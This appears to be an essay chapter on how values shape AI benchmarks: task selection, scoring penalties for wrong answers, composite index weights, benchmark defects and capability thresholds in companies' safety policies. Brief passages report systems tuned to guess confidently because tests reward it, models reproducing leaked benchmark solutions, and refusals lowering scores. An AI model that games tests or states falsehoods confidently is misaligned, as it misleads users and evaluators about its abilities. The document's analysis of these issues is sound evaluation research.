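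To build HELM, released in 2022, researchers at Stanford University first mapped what people might use a language model for and which qualities they might want in it. They then picked 16 core scenarios and, where they could, measured seven qualities in each: accuracy, calibration (whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They also listed what they had left out, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English.

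HELM's builders relied on values at least as much as SuperGLUE's did, and feasibility limited them too. But readers of HELM could see which uses its builders had considered and which they had skipped, while someone who saw only a SuperGLUE average could easily forget that people had chosen the eight tasks.

### What do researchers say they value?

To find out what machine learning researchers value, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property presented as desirable.

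Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers, generalization in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight didn't mention any social need the work might serve, and only four argued rigorously that their work met one. One paper discussed possible negative effects, and another mentioned them without discussion. Over the same decade, the share of papers with corporate authors or funding nearly doubled, to 79 per cent.

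Deciding which values a sentence expresses takes judgment. Pairs of annotators agreed 87 per cent of the time, but the agreement was only moderate once Birhane and colleagues allowed for chance. Such disagreement matters little for a difference as large as 96 papers against none. It is harder to say what the difference means, because someone who has proved that an algorithm runs faster may care deeply about justice but see no reason to mention it in a short technical paper. The sample also stops just before 2020, when NeurIPS began to ask authors about the broader impact of their work.

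Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers define and apply the leading values, including generalization and quantitative evidence, in ways that favour people who are already powerful. A defender of the value-free ideal might instead find the counts reassuring, since these two look like epistemic values. But even without the claim about power, there is a problem with performance, the most popular value, because it is always measured on particular tasks. An author who reports a better score on an established benchmark adopts somebody else's choice of tasks, usually without having to defend it.

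### Using what is to hand

*Measuring what Matters* reviews 445 benchmark articles, most of them from the early 2020s. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark's builders had defined what they wanted to measure and where they had found their questions. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent gave a definition, but the experts judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, as one would expect when builders test for a thick concept such as "harmlessness". By these figures, only about 41 per cent of the articles offered a widely agreed definition. Without a definition of harmlessness, nobody can judge whether a set of questions covers it.

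Many benchmark builders used material that was easy to get. Of the articles reviewed, 12.3 per cent relied entirely on such convenience samples and another 27.0 per cent relied on them partly, although a later passage of the review gives 27.0 per cent as the overall figure. Among the same articles, 42.6 per cent reused questions from other benchmarks, 38.2 per cent drew on human examinations and other existing sources, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-life tasks.

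Convenience can be a good reason, but it isn't an epistemic one. A builder who reuses an examination because it is free is like an engineer who wants a simple model because it will run on a cheap chip. The reused examination may also reflect the purposes it was written for. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that pupils can handle by hand. An AI system's score on AIME problems therefore won't show how well it handles large numbers, which language models have struggled with.

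Benchmarks chosen for convenience can leave out abilities that people need, as in medicine. Kathrin Blagec and colleagues compared clinical benchmarks with the tasks that doctors said they wanted AI to help with. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet those needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes this comparison among about 100 critical studies. Because the survey covers only work that finds fault with benchmarks, it is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

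### Work that pays

Commercial interests influence which abilities are tested. Eriksson and colleagues report that companies use benchmark scores to attract customers and investors, and that many benchmarks come from industry and concentrate on abilities with a high potential economic reward. Competition also discourages self-criticism, since researchers gain more by publishing a new system with a top score than by looking carefully for its weaknesses. Industry's share of the largest AI systems rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, and organisations with huge amounts of data and computing power have an advantage on tests where these resources improve scores.

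OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has an economic purpose built into its name. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, wanted to measure how well AI systems do "economically valuable" work, and they chose the work by a rule:

1. Take the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product.
2. Leave out occupations that are not mainly digital. An occupation counts as digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks are, after weighting them by such things as importance and frequency. An AI system, GPT-4o, classified the tasks.
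3. From what remains in each sector, take the five occupations with the largest total wages.

This selection produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

When occupations are ranked by total wages, a smaller occupation can rank above a larger one if it pays more. Half a million people earning $100,000 a year earn $50 billion in total, while a million people earning $40,000 earn $40 billion. Unpaid work, such as looking after a parent at home, adds nothing to the total. The digital rule also excludes physical tasks, so GDPval could include a nurse's paperwork but not washing a patient. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out tasks that depend on people communicating with one another.

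These choices suit GDPval's purpose. People who want to know how AI will affect the economy have good reason to look at wages, and testing a computer program on work that people do with computers is sensible. Patwardhan and colleagues also state their rule exactly enough for anyone to see what it leaves out. Still, readers may take a high score to mean that AI can do most of the work that matters, when the rule treats work as important in proportion to what employers pay for it.

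### Which languages get tested?

Speakers of most languages can learn much less from benchmarks than speakers of English can. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Of these languages, 36 per cent appear in only one dataset. The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest typically have tests for only one to three. In the group of languages with the fewest resources, translation and simple classification make up more than half of the testing, and safety about 1 per cent.

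Tests in languages other than English often began in English. Builders had translated the content in 56 per cent of cases, counting each language in each dataset separately. Translation is cheap because one set of questions can serve dozens of languages, but an English speaker still chose the questions. A medical test written for Boston and translated into Swahili might ask about Lyme disease and leave out malaria. Communities that write their own tests avoid this problem, but Uppadhyay and colleagues find that such tests cover few languages. A builder with a fixed budget has to choose between reaching more people and writing better questions for each language.

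The gap is just as visible in medicine. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) counts 56 medical benchmarks, of which 45 use English and 17 use Chinese. Languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Portuguese appear in only two to six each. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that English was the most common language across 2,024 studies, even though its search excluded English-only benchmarks. This second finding is weaker evidence of the gap than it seems, because people who build benchmarks to compare languages usually include English.

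Letting users set the tasks leaves the choice to whoever takes part. On the website Arena, anyone can put a question to two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better answer. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examines 600 conversations from a dataset collected there in 2023. English accounted for 76.3 per cent of them, compared with an estimated 25.9 per cent of the world's internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, which together account for about 14 per cent of internet users, appeared once each. The site's visitors may have changed since then. To correct any imbalance, the organisers would still have to decide whom the voters should represent, such as internet users or all the people a system might affect.

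### How a choice becomes a standard

Early choices of task can last a long time, even when they were made with little care. For decades, image-processing researchers tested their methods on a photograph known as Lena, taken from the centrefold of the November 1972 *Playboy*. According to the most credible account, a laboratory needed a picture and somebody happened to walk in with the magazine.

Social scientists call this *path dependence*, meaning that an early step makes it more attractive to continue in the same direction. It can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose a researcher can test her new system either on an old benchmark, on which 50 earlier systems have scores, or on a new one that suits her subject better but has no scores yet. Reviewers will want a comparison, so she uses the old one, and the next researcher will have 51 scores to compare with. Meanwhile, other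 people write software for the old benchmark, and developers learn how to do well on it. Steady improvement then makes the task look important and can attract funders who want to support progress.

Eriksson and colleagues cite several findings that fit this account. Bernard Koch and colleagues found that most research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that the dominant ones came from a handful of elite institutions. Simon Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 benchmarks and found that only a small minority were widely used. Koch and David Peterson argue that benchmarks have also narrowed the range of methods. In their view, several older approaches to machine learning declined quickly after about 2014 partly because benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which deep learning researchers could reliably improve by making their systems bigger.

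The last claim is hard to establish. Deep learning might have won under almost any set of tests because it worked better, and we can't rerun the 2010s with different benchmarks. The evidence that funding goes to what can be measured is also indirect. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reports that the AI industry has committed "extraordinary resources" to proving theorems by machine, because it regards this as a key to more general reasoning. The companies may have funded this work because anyone can check a proof and count it, or they may have valued mathematics first and built the tests afterwards.

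The influence of an existing benchmark on what researchers test is easier to see in small decisions. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) measures how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use. It introduces 83 new tasks in 36 occupations that GDPval had left out, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, but the results it reports come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI had already made public. Later researchers can use the new tasks, but they will have to decide whether losing the comparison with earlier results is acceptable.

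A benchmark also stops being useful once every leading system gets nearly full marks, because it no longer separates them and people need a new one. *rip classic benchmarks*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the old approach as using only text, choosing tasks that are quick to do and easy to grade, and making sure that human experts still do better than AI. That approach is now obsolete, and the essay recommends dropping one restriction at a time, for instance by adding pictures or setting longer tasks. Each change takes more time and money, so the next generation of tests will depend a good deal on what somebody is willing to pay for.

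### Are famous problems a good test?

Mathematicians have argued in public about what a benchmark should reward. By September 2026, AI systems could solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists then declared, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), that AI companies' push to solve such problems as a benchmark was harming the subject.

The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. For generations, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a company gets the solution from an AI system and announces it in a hurry, people may have the answer without the insight, the discussion or the simplification. The medallists warn that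 producing true-or-false verdicts at an ever faster pace could damage the conditions in which new ideas develop.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in sequences of differences that helped him years later, so he accepts that people learn from problems they don't solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) rejects the declaration's ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others try to understand in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group, which includes him, that its temperament is wrong. Because these experts disagree about values while agreeing on most of the facts, a benchmark builder can't settle the question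 by consulting them.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, contains two further replies. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by counting their papers and citations. He thinks the profession adopted a poor proxy long before the AI companies did. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed, for example when computers began to assist with proofs. He thinks it would itself be a discovery if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines. Although Nguyen works for one of the companies under criticism, he is right that we would learn something about the problems. However, mathematicians could still lose something.

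I think the medallists and their critics are partly talking about different things. A hard open problem has advantages as a test of AI, because developers can't have trained a system on a solution nobody has found, and experts or a proof-checking program can tell whether an answer is correct. The declaration is mainly about what happens to mathematics when companies compete on this test, and a benchmark can do harm by becoming popular even if it measures an ability well.

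Greg Burnham, who writes for the newsletter *Gradient Updates*, thinks a good benchmark should help to answer a bigger question than whether AI can do one specific task. His list of such questions, in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), includes whether AI can move from narrow tasks to whole jobs, whether it can do AI research, and whether it can come up with new ideas. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems addresses the last of these. Its builders select problems with a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as a new idea, so any AI solution should be worth studying. This partly addresses the medallists' complaint, because the builders treat a solution as something to examine as well as count.

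Burnham says openly that he chose questions he thinks will govern AI's effect on the world. They lean towards economic impact and the causes of progress in AI. Someone who began by asking which patients get the worst advice would want different benchmarks. He also notes that scores on existing benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects, so the choice of tasks may affect the ranking of systems less than expected. But this correlation can only be measured for abilities that someone has already chosen to test.

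## How do scoring rules express values?

Suppose that two AI systems take the same test of 100 questions. System A answers all of them, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. System B gets 70 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer the other 25. To rank the two systems, somebody has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *k* points and declining costs nothing, then A scores 80 − 20*k* and B scores 70 − 5*k*. The scores are equal when *k* is two-thirds. A leads below that and B above it:

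| *k* | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 1/2 | 70 | 67.5 |
| 2/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 20 | 55 |

Two people can agree about which answers are right and still disagree about which system is better, because they can choose different values of *k*, which measures how bad a wrong answer is compared with how good a right one is. Someone who wants help with a crossword could set *k* near zero, since she can check each suggestion against the grid. A hospital where a doctor takes over whenever the system declines to answer would want a much higher *k*. A village clinic with no doctor might choose a value in between, because its patients are also worse off when the system declines. A benchmark builder who reports only the percentage of right answers sets *k* to zero, whether or not she thought about it.

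The penalty also determines when a system should guess. It should answer only if its probability of being right is above *k* / (1 + *k*), the same rule as for the fall detector's alarm. When *k* is two-thirds, the threshold is 40 per cent. If A and B did equally well on the 75 questions that B answered, A got 10 of the other 25 right, which is exactly 40 per cent.

### Penalties for wrong answers

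When *k* is zero, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why AI systems confidently state falsehoods. Developers tune their systems to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

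The incentive to guess follows from the arithmetic, but how much false information it causes is less clear. Kalai and colleagues also show that the initial training on text produces errors by itself, and they report no experiment in which changing the scoring made systems more honest.

They propose telling the system to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A level of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but they consider that impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary level as long as the instructions state it. Stating the level makes the test fairer to the systems being tested, but a hospital choosing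 between A and B would still have to work out which level suits its patients.

Some benchmarks already penalise mistakes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 hard factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It sets *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 1, so the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 got the most answers right, at 39 per cent each, but Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest with 36 per cent right because it made fewer mistakes. The published rates imply that Claude scores higher than GPT-5 when *k* is above about 0.2, and higher than Grok 4 when *k* is above about 0.4.

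The instructions said that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the systems had to guess the penalty for a wrong answer.

A system that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36, because nearly all the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, people are better off without those systems, at least for questions this hard. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd could choose a lower *k* or deduct something for declining. Jackson and colleagues regard the high rank of a system that always declines as a limitation, and suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer.

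The penalty has continued to affect the rankings as the systems have improved. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 per cent, but came third with the penalty, scoring 20 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with or without the penalty. It gets 79 per cent of the questions right and scores 67, so it gets about 12 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets at most 4 or 5 per cent wrong, so it would take the lead if *k* were about 12, and perhaps if *k* were much lower.

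People who care only about avoiding falsehoods might prefer to rank systems by *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. LFM3-1.7B, a very small system, ranks third on that measure. A system that can answer few questions correctly can still do well if it usually declines to answer the rest.

Systems also decline questions for safety reasons. *GPQA Diamond* is a set of graduate-level science questions, some of which touch on subjects that Claude Fable 5 refuses to discuss. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model came second with 93.18 per cent when an older system answered the questions it had refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it fell to 55.56 per cent and 94th place. A biologist who needs answers would probably care about the lower figure. Someone who worries about biological weapons may think some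 of the refusals deserve credit.

### Whose answers count as right?

Counting mistakes requires an answer key. Many benchmarks take theirs from an existing examination, and others pay experts or members of the public to label the data. *Measuring what Matters* found that 81.3 per cent of the benchmark articles it reviewed scored at least some answers by checking whether they exactly matched the key, while 13.0 per cent used human ratings. Exact matching works well for arithmetic, but it hides any disagreement among the people who wrote the key.

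Experts often disagree. Two of the expert reviewers for *Measuring what Matters* separately classified the same 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides a more striking example. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source programs, the people who decide which code changes to accept, to review proposed changes without knowing who had written them. The proposals included 47 that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 13 percentage points higher or lower, and the reviewers lacked some of their usual automatic checks. Even so, a benchmark that used one maintainer's verdicts as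 its answer key would presumably mark much acceptable work as wrong.

Benchmark builders often settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose three doctors judge whether each of 100 pieces of medical advice is safe. All three agree that 60 are safe, and one doctor objects to each of the other 40. By majority vote all 100 are safe, and the answer key doesn't record the 40 objections. If the objections were slips that any of them might have made, little is lost, and the vote may be more reliable than a single doctor. But if all 40 came from the same doctor, a paediatrician, the key leaves out what she knows about children.

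Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes several tests in which three AI systems act as judges, and these tests settle split votes in different ways. If two judges approve an answer and one doesn't, a test on medical records follows the majority and gives full marks. A legal test gives two-thirds of a mark, provided that the work contains no serious falsehood. A test of office work uses the verdict of one judge picked at random from the three. The last two methods give the same result on average, and both let a minority of judges affect the score.

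METR adjusted for disagreement by dividing every score by 68 per cent, so if maintainers approved 34 per cent of a system's work, METR reported 50 per cent. This adjustment makes sense if the maintainers' rejections of human work were random noise, but less sense if maintainers have different ideas of what good code is. METR thinks that subjective judgment played a part in their final decisions.

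### Nine tests in one number

A single overall score requires further choices. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which many people use to compare AI systems, is a weighted average of nine tests. Version 5.0.1 assigns these weights:

| Category | Test | What the systems do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across business software | 5% |
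| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source programs | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work by typed commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% |

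Each category therefore counts for a quarter. Artificial Analysis publishes these figures and justifies the index in general terms, saying that its method emphasises fairness and real-world use and that the index is a more useful summary than any other. That doesn't explain why science should count for as much as office work. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they suit only someone who cares equally about all four categories.

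Artificial Analysis gives a more specific reason for the weights in its separate indexes for particular professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, they reflect how often each ability appears in real tasks in the field. In the finance index, for instance, multi-step office work counts for 30 per cent and business knowledge for 25 per cent. This is a better justification because a reader can check it. But frequency isn't the same as importance. A hospital that weighted conditions by frequency would give very little weight to heart attacks, even though they can be fatal.

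The weights given to different categories can change which of two systems ranks higher. The writer Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, which average about 26. If an office gave half the weight to knowledge work and divided the rest equally among the other categories, the system would score about 31. If a laboratory did the same with science, it would score about 22. A rival that scored 26 in every category would tie with Mistral Large 4 on the published index, but rank below it with the office's weights and above it with the laboratory's.

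How much each test affects the index also depends on how its score is scaled, not just on its published weight. AA-Briefcase produces an *Elo rating*, a number based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts this rating for the index by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 200 Elo points therefore adds a tenth of the available marks, or 1.5 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 3 points, although the published weight would still be 15 per cent.

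The choice of tests changes too. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that in version 4.0, Artificial Analysis replaced some older tests with work that people are paid to do. Later changes lowered scores even though the systems had not changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on 9 June 2026 and 60 a week later, under version 4.1, though it still came first.

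### Averages, single failures and cost

Whoever writes a scoring rule must also decide whether good work can make up for bad. In AutomationBench-AA, a system that breaks a safety rule, or *guardrail*, gets zero for the whole task. Otherwise, it gets credit for the share of objectives it completes. A system that completes nine of ten objectives but breaks a guardrail therefore scores lower than a system that completes only one objective and breaks no guardrails.

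This rule is much stricter than an average, but it is lenient in giving a system that breaks a guardrail the same score as one that does nothing, though the first may have done harm. Someone who thought harm was worse than inaction would give it negative marks, as *AA-Omniscience* does for wrong answers.

GDP.pdf has 100 tasks with a total of 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion for its task. A system that met each criterion 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would succeed in only about half its attempts. Artificial Analysis also reports the average share of criteria met, but not as the main result. Another of its tests requires a system to succeed in all five attempts at a task. A system that succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts would succeed in all five only 59 per cent of the time. The 59 per cent figure should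 matter to a company that wants to leave a system unsupervised, but it need not matter to someone who can look over five drafts and keep the best one.

Artificial Analysis leaves cost out of the index but reports the average cost per task beside it. In July 2026 it gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54 at $0.31 per task, while GPT-5.5, which had scored 55 in June, cost $0.99. A firm with 10,000 tasks would pay $9,900 instead of $3,100 for roughly one extra point. Reporting the two figures separately lets each buyer decide what a point is worth. But a reader who looks only at the ranking, which gives cost no weight, will see GPT-5.5 ahead.

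### Defects and value choices

Some flaws in scoring rules don't reflect anyone's values. *SWE-bench Verified* is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source programs. A system tries to fix each problem, and hidden automatic tests check the result. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped vet the problems, with three reviewing each one.

Many faulty problems got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's systems couldn't solve reliably. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent.

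In one case, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three faults but the description covers only one. Some answers had also leaked into developers' training data. OpenAI found that systems from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

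A coding benchmark that fails a correct fix or passes a memorised one is defective by anyone's values. A buyer and a government may want different things from the benchmark, but neither benefits from these errors. A developer might profit from leaked solutions but couldn't defend the resulting score as a measure of skill. How many defects to tolerate and how much to spend on removing them are still value judgments.

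Formulas can also contain defects that probably nobody wants, such as lowering a system's total for a correct answer. The Intelligence Index gives accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* a weight of 10 per cent and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and it declines or gets partly right the other 9. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of the 21 questions it doesn't get fully right, or 57 per cent. If it correctly answered one question that it now declines, the rate would rise to 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. The system would gain 0.10 points on the index for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination.

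By contrast, whether code should only have to pass tests or should also satisfy a maintainer is a value choice. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would accept a system's work. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, and a system that fails one gets zero. The remaining criteria are weighted by importance. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such criteria is inherently subjective.

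In one task, a system has to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. Users would see the same message, but the solution fails a blocker because a programmer who later changed the function might split the warning in two. The risk matters to someone who will maintain the program for ten years, but not to someone who only needs to run it once.

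METR's study shows both kinds of problem. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, though the systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback. The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or because they broke other code, so the tests had missed real faults. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. A user who never reads the code could reasonably count changes rejected only for style or conventions as successes.

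It isn't always clear whether a test requirement is a defect or a value choice. OpenAI considers it a defect when tests check for something the description doesn't mention, whereas Lu and colleagues deliberately keep their descriptions short and expect a system to infer what the maintainer wants. A careful newcomer could learn a project's habits from its code and guidelines, but could hardly guess that a new function had to be named `get_annotation`. A requirement that nobody could have discovered is a defect, but people can reasonably disagree about how much a system should have to infer.

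## What do thresholds for dangerous AI decide?

A threshold for dangerous AI is the level of some measurement at which a developer or a government restricts a system. Suppose testers find a 4 per cent chance that a new system would give serious help to someone planning an attack. If *R* is the harm of restricting a harmless system and *D* the harm of releasing a dangerous one, the fall detector's rule tells the developer to restrict the system when the probability of danger is above

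*R* / (*R* + *D*).

If a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold is 10 per cent and the developer releases the system. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent and the developer restricts it. The decision changes at a ratio of 24. Two officials could accept every number in the testers' report and still disagree about whether to release the system if one thinks the ratio is about 10 and the other about 50.

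### What the rule leaves out

The 4 per cent is uncertain too. Three testers might put the chance of danger at 1, 2 and 9 per cent, which gives an average of 4 and a median of 2. If a missed danger is 32 times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold is about 3 per cent, so an official would restrict the system if they used the average and release it if they used the median. Minimising expected harm requires using the average, but a cautious official might prefer the highest estimate, as one might for a power plant in an earthquake zone.

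The rule also offers only two options, releasing the system or restricting it. Suppose a needless restriction counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed danger counts as 99, and the chance that the system is dangerous is 4%. The expected harm is 0.04 × 99, or 3.96 units, if the system is released now and 0.96 if it is restricted. If another month of testing would settle the question, and the delay does 0.1 units of harm, then testing is much better than either. A developer could also let only vetted customers use the system, or release it in a way that can be reversed. A company that runs a system on its own computers can withdraw it if a problem appears, but it can't recall a system that people have already downloaded.

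The two errors harm different people. A needless restriction hurts the developer and its customers, while the victims of an attack may never have used the system. Suppose again that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, but that the developer bears all the harm from the restriction and only 1 per cent of the harm from an attack. If the developer counted only its own losses, it would restrict the system only when the chance of danger was above about 50 per cent, whereas counting everyone's losses puts the threshold at 1 per cent.

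Finally, the rule applies to each release separately. If developers released 25 systems, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 64 per cent. Judging releases separately makes no difference if harms simply add up, but it matters a great deal if a single attack could do damage that nobody would recover from.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

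A *capability threshold* specifies an ability that triggers restrictions on a system, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* specifies how much harm, or what probability of harm, is unacceptable. A system can cross one threshold without crossing the other because risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, what they could do without the system, and how well safeguards work.

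Suppose 50 people a year try to make a weapon, each with one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, and a new system would raise this to one in 1,000. The expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.005 to 0.05 a year. If only 5 people a year were trying, the expected number would be 0.005 even with the system. Testers can find out roughly how much a system helps, but they can't easily find out whether 5 or 50 people are trying.

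In 2024, Leonie Koessler and two colleagues recommended that companies define acceptable risk first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They proposed this compromise because they think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended thresholds for intolerable risk and similarly advised companies to aim for good thresholds rather than perfect ones, because there is so little data.

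The two kinds of threshold can lead to different conclusions about the same AI systems, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows. The review deals with the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research itself. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the systems Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those systems had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning level is meant to be reached while the risk is still low, much as toxicologists set a reference dose well below the dose that harms people.

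### What companies have promised

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies for severe risks, and nine of these used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind also covered harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA and Cohere covered discrimination. A harm that a policy doesn't list has no threshold, so choosing which harms to list is a judgment about what matters.

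The policies described the threshold for weapons in different ways:

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
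| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Enabling them to develop a biological weapon |
| Microsoft | A PhD-level expert, or someone with a medium level of skill | "Meaningful uplift" with a novel weapon for the expert, or a known one for the other |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

These thresholds date from 2025, and companies revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. When a company changes a threshold, it can reach a different verdict on the same system.

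None of the descriptions in the table contains a number. Suppose a trial finds that novices with ordinary internet access complete 20 per cent of the steps in a laboratory procedure, and those with an AI system complete 30 per cent. Someone still has to decide whether a difference of 10 percentage points is meaningful. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. That is a fair reason, but flexibility also lets a company decide what "meaningful" means after it has seen the results, when it may badly want to release the system. xAI and Magic relied more heavily on numerical benchmarks. A numerical threshold is harder to reinterpret, but somebody has to choose it, and the benchmark may be a poor stand-in for a real attack.

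Whether a system crosses a threshold depends partly on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI compared its systems with what people could do in 2021, and Google DeepMind compared its own with a world without generative AI. Suppose a company instead compared each new system with the AI systems already available, and restricted only those that raised an attacker's chance of success by more than 1 percentage point. Ten successive systems could each add half a point, together raising the chance from 1 to 6 per cent, without any of them crossing the threshold.

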